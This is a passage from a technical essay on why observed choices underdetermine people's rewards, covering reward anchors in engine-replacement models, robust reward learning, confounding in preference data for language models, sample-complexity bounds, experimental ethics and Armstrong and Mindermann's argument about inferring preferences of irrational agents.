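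Suppose a firm can keep or replace each engine once per period. A new engine that the firm keeps is worn by the next period, and γ is 0.9. In the records, the firm replaces 11 percent of new engines and 11 percent of worn engines each period. An economist assumes that replacing an engine has a reward of −3. By step 1, the value of keeping an engine is 2.1 higher than the value of replacing it. By step 2, both states have a value of about −7.8. By step 3, keeping an engine has a reward of −0.9, whether it is new or worn. The economist concludes that worn engines cost no more to run than new ones.

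But suppose the firm can sell the old engine for 1 if it is new and for nothing if it is worn. Replacing a worn engine then has a reward of −4. Suppose also that the true reward for keeping an engine is 0 if it is new and −1 if it is worn. A worn engine costs 1 more to run, but it also costs 1 more to replace, so wear has no effect on the firm's choices. These rewards fit the records exactly as well as the economist's.

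Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call the assumption far from innocuous. The example supports both views. Some reward function with the assumed anchor values will fit whatever the firm does under the given dynamics, so the assumption never conflicts with the records, even if it is false. An error that is the same in every state does little harm, though errors that differ between states do more. If replacing any engine had really cost 4, all the learned rewards would have been too high by 1, but the economist would still have predicted correctly how the firm responds to a fixed payment or to a change in how engines wear. Only predictions that use the cost itself, such as the effect of a subsidy that covers half of it, would have been wrong.

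It is easy to overlook differences in the anchor's reward between states. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, who use stopping as the anchor and give it a reward of 0. But stopping at a cliffhanger may be more unpleasant than stopping after the mystery is solved. The model would then count some of the displeasure of stopping as pleasure in reading on. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026), also in Rawat and Rust's survey, offer a more flexible anchor, which requires the economist to know only that a particular mix of actions has an average reward of 0 in every state. This knowledge, too, has to come from outside the records.

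### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

The economist's model of the firm is wrong but makes some correct predictions. The table compares the model's predictions with what the firm would do after three different changes. The figures are the percentages of engines the firm replaces each period.

| Change | New engines, true | Worn engines, true | Model, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 11 |
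| Government pays 1 per replacement | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Government pays half the net cost of each replacement | 32 | 43 | 35 |
| New engines no longer wear out | 5 | 51 | 11 |

The fixed payment works like the motorway toll, so the model still predicts the firm's behaviour correctly even though its rewards are wrong. It also correctly predicts how much the firm gains from the payment. If the government instead pays half of the net cost, the true payment for a worn engine is 2, but the model predicts 1.5 because it has the wrong cost.

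The model does worst when the dynamics change. Its rewards of −0.9 and −3 are the logarithms of the firm's choice probabilities, −0.12 and −2.22, each lowered by 0.78. Apart from that constant, they are the same kind of rewards that would send the commuter towards a closed motorway as often as before, so the model predicts the same behaviour under any dynamics. It does not predict that the firm would hurry to replace its remaining worn engines once new ones lasted for ever.

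Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues study in general which predictions the records determine even when they do not determine the rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, these researchers find that the records do determine important classes of predictions in such cases, although other predictions can depend heavily on the model's assumptions. An economist can therefore check whether the records determine a particular prediction without first working out every reward.

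### Exclusion restrictions and natural experiments

Records sometimes contain the variation an experimenter would have created. Suppose the firm also has a depot on flat ground where new engines don't wear out. It would replace 5 percent of the new engines there and 51 percent of the worn ones, and these rates would be inconsistent with the economist's rewards. Records from both depots would together determine all four rewards up to a constant, without an anchor.

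This works only if the flat ground affects how engines wear but not the rewards. Economists call such an assumption an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes a variable from the reward function while allowing it to affect the dynamics. The assumption may well be false here, since buses on flat ground also burn less fuel. The two environments would then have different rewards, and the economist might attribute to engine wear a difference caused by fuel use.

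Exclusion restrictions can also help determine how patient people are. If something affects only a person's future prospects, it should change what she does today only if she cares about the future. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that certain restrictions on rewards determine the discount factor, as long as people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

In a *natural experiment*, something outside the researcher's control changes people's surroundings. If a bridge closes, the learner can compare drivers' routes before and after. But the change may be too small for the learner to identify much. On a map of 1,000 junctions where drivers can always wait, the learner needs to see changes in the effects of at least 999 actions, and closing a bridge changes the effects of only two, one at each end.

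The timing of the closure can also mislead the learner. If the city closes the bridge during the school holidays because traffic is light, the drivers before and after it closes are different people with different errands. A learner that treats them as the same drivers will mistake the effects of the holidays for effects of the closure.

If a policy has changed often, economists can sometimes predict its effects from how people responded, without inferring their preferences. Gillingham and colleagues could not do this for Denmark's car tax because it has hardly varied. Even when this method is available, it does not show whether people are better off, and it gives little guidance on policies unlike any tried before.

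### Allowing for the worst remaining reward

When the records leave several reward functions standing, most methods pick one of them and carry on as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer whose largest possible error is smallest:

best answer = the x that minimises max over r of loss(r, x)

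Here r ranges over every reward function that fits the feedback, and the loss depends on what the answer is for. For a prediction, the loss is how far off it would be if r were the true reward function. For a policy, the loss is how much worse it would do under r than the best policy for r. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that purpose.

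Suppose the economist knows the reward for replacing a new engine, but knows only that an engine's resale value when new is between 0 and 1. The economist can then predict only that, if new engines stop wearing out, the firm will replace between 11 and 51 percent of its worn ones. The safest prediction is 31 percent, which is off by at most 20 percentage points, while an economist who picked a resale value arbitrarily could be off by 40. For the fixed payment, the prediction is 25 percent whatever the resale value, so the same records have zero uninformativeness for that question.

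Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, on a road with three lanes. She values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2, and the learner has to estimate how much more reward she would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons) are consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate is 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from that range could be wrong by 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which way Alice would rather steer, and a method that reported a single reward function would have hidden that uncertainty.

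The algorithm only estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another, although the principle applies more generally. With enough data, its error is provably at most the uninformativeness plus a small ε. More data of the same kind reduces ε but does not change the uninformativeness. The principle also guards equally against every remaining reward function, so a few far-fetched ones can make the answer very cautious.

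Caution of this sort could help prevent the catastrophes that a bound on the number of mistakes still allows. Before the self-driving car acts, it could work out how badly each road might turn out. On the third day, θ could be anywhere between −1 and 0, and either road might leave the passenger at least 0.45 worse off. A car allowed to risk a loss of no more than 0.1 would ask her first. Amin and colleagues' bound does not cover these questions, because it relies on cuts through the centre of the ellipsoid, and an answer that confirms the learner's plan may rule out only a small part of it. A cautious learner could therefore avoid every large mistake but still have to ask a great many questions.

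### Whether more data brings more variation

The Google Maps team learned from 110 million trips. That many trips greatly reduces sampling error, but the trips help distinguish two explanations only if they include situations where the explanations predict different choices.

Potential shaping is probably not the main difficulty here. On a road map, each turn leads to the same street for every driver, so the model can store a reward for each stretch of road. Shaping is then harmless, even after a road closes.

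Preferences are harder to infer when features always occur together. Suppose the scenic route in some region always takes five minutes longer than the alternative. A traveller who values the view at 6 and each minute at 1 gains 1 by taking it, and so does a traveller who values the view at 1 and doesn't mind how long the trip takes. The two behave identically on all 110 million trips. If a new tunnel then makes the other route five minutes faster, the first traveller switches to the tunnel and the second stays with the view. The learner could have told them apart from a few trips in another town where scenic roads are only slightly slower.

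Google's trips presumably contain much variation of this kind, since people set out from many places at many times of day. But the model has 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip, so the trips may provide little evidence about some parameters, even though each trip involves many turns. Testing the model on more trips over the same roads might not reveal this problem. Rawat and Rust mention an earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes it had not been trained on. The test shows that the model predicts well on Pittsburgh's existing roads, but not whether it would still do so if the roads changed.

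Travellers also choose where to live and when to drive. If people who love scenery move to the coast, a learner that observes trips along the coast will overestimate how much the average traveller values views. Observing more of these trips will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### People's choices between a language model's answers

The same problem affects the data that developers use to train language models. They show a person two answers to a prompt, record which she prefers, and fit a reward model to predict such choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a problem of cause and effect. The prompt and the two answers are like a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice is the outcome. The reward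 model has to predict her choice for prompts and answers that nobody has been shown.

Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the choices, so these data also leave one number per prompt undetermined. This doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Even for those comparisons, developers can infer from observed choices what people would choose in other cases only under certain conditions, including that nothing unobserved affects both which texts a person sees and which she prefers, and that every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

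Users who write their own prompts can break the first condition. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer technical answers more often. Suppose experts are 10 percent of users but ask 90 percent of the specialised questions, and they prefer the technical answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. Users asking specialised questions would then prefer the technical answer 74 percent of the time. A reward model that can't tell who is asking would predict that same 74 percent for a patient, whose actual rate is 20 percent.

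If developers assigned the prompts at random, the figure would fall to 26 percent, which is right for the average user but still wrong for experts. To serve both experts and non-experts, the developers need to know which group each person belongs to and to have enough ratings of specialised questions from non-experts. Such ratings may be rare when users choose their own prompts.

The second condition cannot hold for whole texts, because there are far too many of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require it only for the features that people care about, such as completeness, tone and length. Even this may fail, because complete answers are usually long and the data may contain hardly any that are both complete and short. Training then cannot separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length. If the reward model ends up rewarding length, the developers will train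 the language model to pad its answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions to separate features that tend to occur together. For example, to separate length from completeness, developers could shorten a complete answer without removing anything important and ask people to compare the two versions. This is a small change to the environment, and much easier to make than a physical one such as moving a road.

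## What observing and experimenting on people costs

A learner that studies people can have too few distinct environments, too few people willing to be observed in them, or too few repeated observations of the same person. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. A developer can shorten a language model's answer in minutes, but someone still has to read both versions and choose between them. A city may have records of a million drivers but only one road network. A psychologist can redesign a computer task between sessions but may have each volunteer for only an hour. A career adviser may meet thousands of nurses, but most of them chose nursing only once.

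### When many people can stand in for one

Rolland and colleagues assume that the experts in their different environments all share one reward function. If they do, and the noise σ is also the same for everyone, observing a hundred people once each is as useful as observing one person a hundred times. Pooling people's choices can mislead the learner if their reward functions differ.

Suppose half of a town's commuters value the motorway at 2σ more than the river road, and the other half value it at 2σ less. The first group takes the motorway 88 percent of the time and the second 12 percent. A learner that records one choice from each commuter sees an even split and may conclude that the typical commuter has no preference. If a toll then lowers the value of the motorway by σ for everyone, the learner predicts that 27 percent will still take it, but 39 percent actually will.

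Observing each commuter a second time would have exposed the mistake. Indifferent commuters take the same road on both mornings half of the time, but these commuters do so 79 percent of the time. While the roads and tolls stay the same, the learner can't discover this by observing more commuters once each, because an indifferent population and a divided one both split evenly between the roads.

### How long it takes to know a policy

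Most theorems about identifying rewards assume that the learner knows the agent's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues justify this by supposing that the learner watches one agent for a very long time. If the agent visits every state infinitely often, the frequency of each action in each state converges to its true probability. A softmax agent meets this condition if some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other.

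The mouse in the three rooms fails this condition because no door leads back to room C, so an experimenter would have to keep carrying the mouse there. Even where the condition holds, the learner can't work out from it how long to wait.

Suppose a commuter reaches a certain junction only when an accident diverts her, about once in 100 mornings. The learner wants to estimate the probability p that she turns left there, to within 0.05 and with 95 percent confidence. The usual approximation for the number of visits is

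n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/0.05²

If she turns left half the time, this gives 385 visits. At one visit per 100 mornings, collecting them would take about 38,500 mornings, or 175 years of commuting. An experimenter who could start her trips at the junction would need only 385 trips. Alternatively, 385 commuters with identical preferences could supply the data in about 100 mornings each.

An accurate probability estimate may still give an inaccurate reward, because a softmax learner works with logarithms of probabilities. When p is 0.5, an error of 0.05 changes the inferred difference in value between the two turns by 0.2σ. When p is 0.1, the formula requires only 139 visits, but the same error can change the inferred difference by about 0.7σ. Reducing that to 0.2σ would take nearly 1,100 visits. If she never turned left in the records, the estimated probability would be zero and the inferred difference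 infinite.

A perfectly optimal agent with one best action in each state is much cheaper to study, since a single visit shows what it always does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier theoretical work for relying on this assumption. The remaining cost is that of reaching every state once. A derivation in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) implies that the learner will succeed with probability at least 1 − δ after

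N = ln(S/δ)/p_min

demonstrations, where S is the number of states the agent visits and p_min is the chance that one demonstration includes the rarest of them. With 16 junctions, a rarest junction that comes up once in 100 mornings, and δ at 0.05, N is 577. Assuming that the commuter never errs therefore cuts 38,500 mornings to fewer than 600, but the saving comes from the assumption and disappears if she does err.

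### What the sample-complexity bounds count

A *sample-complexity bound* gives the number of observations a learner needs to reach a chosen accuracy and confidence. These observations may not involve a person.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples it takes to estimate the whole consistent set. The learner can query any state directly, without having to travel there. It succeeds if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in every entry, and vice versa. For dynamics that don't change over time, they prove that in the worst case any learner needs at least

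(H²SA/512ε²)(½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples, where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. They also prove that sampling every state and action equally often is enough, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

Those constants matter in practice. For 16 states, four actions, 12 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 1/32, the lower bound is about 8,900 samples, while the guarantee for uniform sampling requires about 1.5 billion. The theorems show how the number of samples needed grows with the size of the problem, but they are too imprecise for planning the size of a study.

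The main theorem also assumes the expert's policy is known, so its samples are used to learn where each action leads. An engineer could collect them by testing the machinery, with no expert present. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues treat the opposite case, in which the dynamics are known and the policy is not. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, one query per state is enough.

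Their harder case is an expert who is optimal but sometimes varies her choice between equally good actions. For such an expert, it matters only whether she ever takes an action, because taking it even once shows that it is as good as any other. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which she takes any action that she takes at all. The learner then needs at least

(S/(4 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))) ln(1/δ)

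samples in the worst case. With 16 states and δ at 0.05, this is about 114 samples if π_min is 0.1 and about 1,190 if it is 0.01. As π_min approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity. The reason is simple: if she takes the back road once in 100 visits, the learner needs 299 visits to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. Until then, the learner may believe that the back road is far worse than her usual one, when in fact she values the two equally.

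Accurate knowledge of the dynamics can matter more when the learner restricts the rewards it considers. Metelli and colleagues show this for the common assumption that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half, and the alternative does so with probability exactly one half. An optimal agent takes the first action. If the learner estimates the first probability to be slightly below one half, it must conclude that the agent prefers the bad state. An arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can therefore change the estimated set of rewards by a large fixed amount. Without such restrictions, small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in the set.

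### States that are hard to reach

Outside a simulator, a learner usually can't query whichever state it chooses. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to travel through the environment and asks an expert along the way which action to take. In their example, four paths lead to different objects. The expert may prefer treasure to a carrot but still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner therefore has to explore the paths as well as listen to the advice.

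In the worst case, their method needs about as many samples as one that can query any state. That bound grows with H⁵SA/ε², where H is the length of a run, so doubling H multiplies the bound by 32. Metelli and colleagues later pointed out a gap in the guarantee, which is that the method may recover rewards outside the range that the learner started with.

Lindner and colleagues argue that errors in states that are difficult to reach hardly affect the learned policy. If the learned reward is wrong by 1 in a state that no policy visits more than once in 100 runs, the error reduces the reward earned by at most about 0.01 per run. This reasoning is sound while the dynamics stay the same and the error stays small. If a new road layout sends the commuter through the junction every morning, the loss can be a hundred times as large. If the rare state is a crash whose reward is wrong by 1,000, the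 loss can reach 10 per run even under the old dynamics.

A learner that works from fixed records can't explore. For this case, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites a bound that grows with H⁴S²C*/ε². The factor C* measures coverage, and it is large when the records seldom contain the situations that matter for the policies in question. Collecting more records of the usual situations doesn't lower it.

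Two newer results for softmax agents are less affected by rare states because they measure the error differently. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first estimate the expert's policy from one long run, then use least squares to select a single reward function that fits it. They acknowledge that this picks one of the reward functions that fit and doesn't resolve the ambiguity among them. They weight the squared error by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. An error of 1 for every action in a state where the expert spends one percent of her time adds only 0.01 to the total, so a learner can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare states such as emergencies.

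Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not assume that the demonstrations cover every state. Their bound on the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features in the reward, so a reward with 20 features needs about twice as many demonstrations as one with ten. For deterministic dynamics, they prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

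This is consistent with the figure of 38,500 mornings because the two learners make different assumptions. If the reward is a weighted sum of distance, time and scenery, the commuter's choices at ordinary junctions show how she would weigh these features at the rare one. If the rare junction has something that no other junction has, such as a flooded underpass, her ordinary choices give no information about it. The weight on flooding then stays uncertain, but this uncertainty adds little to the error measure because that weight has little effect on her usual behaviour.

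### How large the datasets are

In robotics, a demonstration usually means that a person steers a robot through a task. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is a large collection of such demonstrations. Over 12 months, 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe recorded about 76,000 demonstrations in 564 scenes, for a total of 350 hours of robot movement, or about 17 seconds per demonstration. The total doesn't include the time people spent moving the robots between scenes, arranging objects and putting them back.

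DROID has on average about 135 demonstrations per scene, which is too few to estimate the probability of even one evenly balanced choice in a scene to within 0.05. For a situation that comes up in one demonstration out of 100, the same estimate would take about half of the whole collection. Newer datasets are larger. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports more than a million recorded runs across 217 tasks. But the operators in both projects carry out assigned tasks, so a learner can find out from their movements how to fold a cloth, but very little about what the operators themselves want.

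Psychologists collect choices much more cheaply. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. That averages fewer than 200 choices per person, about half of what the junction example required for a single probability. Since Psych-101 combines separate studies, most participants presumably appear in only one, so the dataset covers many people and many environments but rarely the same person in several environments.

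A learner could pool the participants' data. This may work well for basic features of memory or learning, but it is riskier for tastes, such as how much people dislike losing money, because tastes differ from person to person.

### Situations nobody can stage

Some situations are rare because they are dangerous. A driver may have to choose between braking and swerving only once in her life, and an experimenter can't put a child in the road to see what the driver does. Crash records contain little information about drivers who avoided a crash by making the same choice.

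Irreversible choices pose a different problem, because the learner can't observe the same person making the same choice repeatedly. Someone who donates a kidney can't donate it again under other conditions. The learner has to pool data from different donors, even though their decisions may depend on beliefs and family ties that they don't share.

Large stakes are difficult to study mainly because they are expensive. Television shows have funded some experiments that universities could not afford. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants on a game show whose Dutch version had a top prize of five million euros. In each round, the contestant chooses between a guaranteed sum from the bank and a gamble over the prizes still in play. This is close to the choice that the omnipotent experimenter offers its mouse.

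The contestants took more risks after they had lost the large prizes, and also after the game had gone unusually well. The value they placed on a gamble therefore depended on how the game had gone so far. A learner would have to include the history of the game in the state, which multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer observations of each. The contestants had also applied to be on television and played in front of an audience, so they may not represent people who face the same sums in private.

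### Consent and review

An experimenter also needs permission. In the United States, the Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. A review board has to weigh the risks against the benefits, and participants normally have to give informed consent. The board can waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver, and if the waiver would not harm the participants' rights or welfare.

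These rules limit a learner that chooses its environments as it goes. A board can't easily judge an environment that the learner has not yet designed, so the researchers would probably have to submit every possible environment in advance. Participants may also leave whenever they like. If people who dislike an environment leave early, the remaining observations come from those who mind it least.

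Facebook ran a large experiment on its users without such a review. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that for one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts with positive words from one group of users and some posts with negative words from another. The experiment covered 689,003 people, including the control groups. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own, a drop of about one word in a thousand.

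The researchers treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an editorial expression of concern. The editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not have to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

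The experiment needed many participants because the effects were small. The largest was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and a study needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. A website can reach that many people in a day, which a university laboratory could never do. Companies that can experiment on this many people could learn more from experiments than most researchers, yet the rule that protects participants in federally funded research may not bind them. The experimenters could have asked every user for specific consent, but people who know what an experiment tests may behave differently.

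The European Union's AI Act restricts some experiments of this kind. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

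A learner that openly offers two routes at different prices is far from crossing this line. One that hides the cheaper route to find out how much a desperate traveller will pay comes closer, and whether it crosses the line would depend largely on the harm. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but the testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which a learner would need to see how people really behave.

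### How well substitutes predict real choices

Researchers who can't stage a situation can simulate it, describe it, shrink its stakes or ask a language model what people would do.

Simulators have the clearest advantage where the real situation is dangerous. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers studies that compared simulators with real roads, and their results were mixed. A simulator has absolute validity if its driving measurements match those from real roads, and relative validity if a change such as a sharper bend shifts them in the same direction as on real roads. Relative validity is enough to learn that drivers slow down in fog, but a softmax learner needs more because it infers the strength of a preference from exact choice frequencies.

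*Hypothetical questions* are better for comparing options than for measuring what people will pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of hypothetical bias in stated preference valuation*, found that hypothetical payments were 35 percent higher than real ones in the median study and many times higher in a few. This overstatement may leave the ranking of the options unchanged but still distort the unit of reward.

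*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports an unusually good test of how well hypothetical comparisons match real choices. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by secret ballot whether to naturalise individual immigrants, after sending voters a leaflet about each applicant. The researchers showed similar profiles to survey respondents and compared the effects of traits such as origin and education with those in the real votes. In the best design, respondents compared two applicants side by side, and the effects came within about two percentage points of the real ones on average. However, the survey closely resembled the real vote, in which people also read a short description and marked a form, so the result is weaker evidence about choices that people make under time pressure or in pain.

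*Small-stakes games* involve real choices, but people might choose differently when more is at stake. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to standard reasoning problems. These students took about 40 percent longer than those who played for small sums, but made nearly the same errors. This suggests small stakes are adequate for studying such errors.

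Preferences about risk carry over less well. *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk in and outside of the laboratory?* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) tested several common measures on a representative panel of the Dutch population. The measures were related to financial decisions in the experiment itself, but not to the financial, health and employment risks participants took in their own lives. A learner that inferred someone's attitude to risk from a game could therefore predict her choices in the next game but be almost useless for predicting whether she would buy insurance.

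*Language models* are the cheapest substitute, and they predict averages much better than they predict individuals. In *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. Binz and colleagues trained a model on Psych-101, and in nearly every experiment it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' existing models did.

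In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's predictions about particular people. They gave the model each person's answers to a long earlier survey and asked it to respond as that person in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own averaged only about 0.2. The model's answers also varied less than people's, so a learner that relied on them would underestimate how much preferences differ. Newer models may do better, but both of these tests compared the model with answers in surveys and online experiments, so even a perfect score would not show how well it predicts behaviour in other settings.

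When a language model predicts behaviour in an environment that no person has faced, it extrapolates from behaviour in other environments, as a learned reward function does. If two reward functions fit all of that behaviour, the model's prediction may agree with one of them, but it adds no evidence about which is right. The model could still reduce the number of observations needed by helping the learner choose which environments to test people in. If its predictions were poor, the learner would waste some observations on uninformative environments, but would still infer rewards from what people did.

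## Whether people choose in the same way when their environment changes

With enough environments and enough observations, a learner could in principle predict what a person would do in any situation. To infer what she wants, it would also need a model of how her wants lead to her choices. Existing methods assume that the learner has this model from the start and that the same model holds in every environment.

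### The same behaviour from different preferences

Suppose a commuter avoids bridges. Wherever the learner puts a bridge, she takes a detour if it reduces her reward by no more than 2 units, and otherwise crosses the bridge. She may find crossing so unpleasant that it has a reward of −2. Or she may have a groundless fear and plan as if crossing had a reward of −2, when in fact it wouldn't bother her at all.

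Let r be the first reward function, r' the second, which has no penalty for bridges, and d = r − r'. The first commuter picks the route with the highest r. The second wants r' but picks the route with the highest r' + d, which equals r. The two therefore behave identically in every possible environment and differ only in what is good for them. If a self-driving car must choose between a bridge and a detour that lowers reward by 1, taking the bridge leaves the first commuter worse off by 1 than the detour would, and the second better off by 1.

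Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between a reward function and a policy a *planner*, which may contain any mistake or bias. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simply that one planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Such a planner can have a separate instruction for every environment, so trying more environments doesn't help the learner identify the reward function.

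Amin and Singh had described two kinds of ambiguity, one harmless and one that experiments can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann add this as a third kind, which is neither. For the commuter, the possible explanations include these four:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A quick drive without bridges | Picks good routes, with some mistakes |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that happens to give her usual routes |
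| Greedy | To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Contrary | The opposite of the first | Picks bad routes by her own standards, with some mistakes |

Even the omnipotent experimenter could not rule out the contrary explanation, that the mouse always picks what it likes least. If that were true, the learner would assign 0.3 to a cell that is really worth 0.7 to the mouse, and would rank the best cell as the worst. The experimenter could not detect the error with 15 environments or any larger number.

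All four explanations predict the same driving, so a learner could use any of them to predict it, but it has to choose one to act on the commuter's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if the planner could be anything, then whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

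### Why simplicity does not settle it

Nobody believes the contrary explanation, but a preference for simple explanations would not be enough for the learner to reject it or the indifferent one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that states both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent explanation is only slightly longer than that program, because it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward function and a reward of 0 everywhere. The contrary explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about as short as the sensible one.

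The sensible explanation is probably longer than the indifferent one, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally. A full account of someone's biases has to include the strength of each one. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of both effects.

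The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also consider counting a program's running time in addition to its length, but this doesn't help because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy.

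A learner with data from many environments could still miss the sensible explanation, by treating its whole description of a person's behaviour as the planner and setting the reward to 0. It could do this even if the description involves something like destinations and planning, as the shortest description of how someone drives on a million different maps surely does.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

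Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as approximately rational and which reward functions are likely, and that it cannot infer these assumptions from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, when a friend misses her flight, we don't conclude that she wanted to miss it. Since people often agree in these judgements, they must share many of the assumptions.

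People don't all share the same assumptions about rational choice. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries. The respondents disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learner that adopts one group's assumptions will sometimes infer preferences that another group would dispute.

One possible assumption is about how the person reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead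 her to call, through different calculations. Someone who could read Alice's thoughts like a computer program, and knew what each part of the program meant, would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

An experimenter might instead deal another hand and show Bob's cards to Alice. If she then folds a winning hand, she presumably wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but say it would work only because we already assume that Alice uses what she knows to get what she wants. The learner needs some such assumption before changing the environment can help.

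### Learning people's biases from tasks with known rewards

If a learner is given what someone wants in some tasks, it can infer how she chooses there and use that to infer what she wants elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea, which requires that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. That assumption alone doesn't rule out that a person wants the opposite of what she pursues, so the paper also assumed either that the rewards in some tasks were known or that the person was close to optimal.

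The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted the future inconsistently, so that a small reward nearby could tempt them away from a larger one, and only one of them foresaw the temptation. Another looked only a few steps ahead. One was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. In the version with known rewards, a neural network learned the planner from 7,000 grids and then inferred the rewards on another 1,000.

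Each score is the reward a robot would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could collect.

| What the learner used | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy but unbiased demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal choices | 67 | 87 | 9 |
| Network trained on softmax choices | 80 | 74 | 91 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 90 | 87 | 91 |
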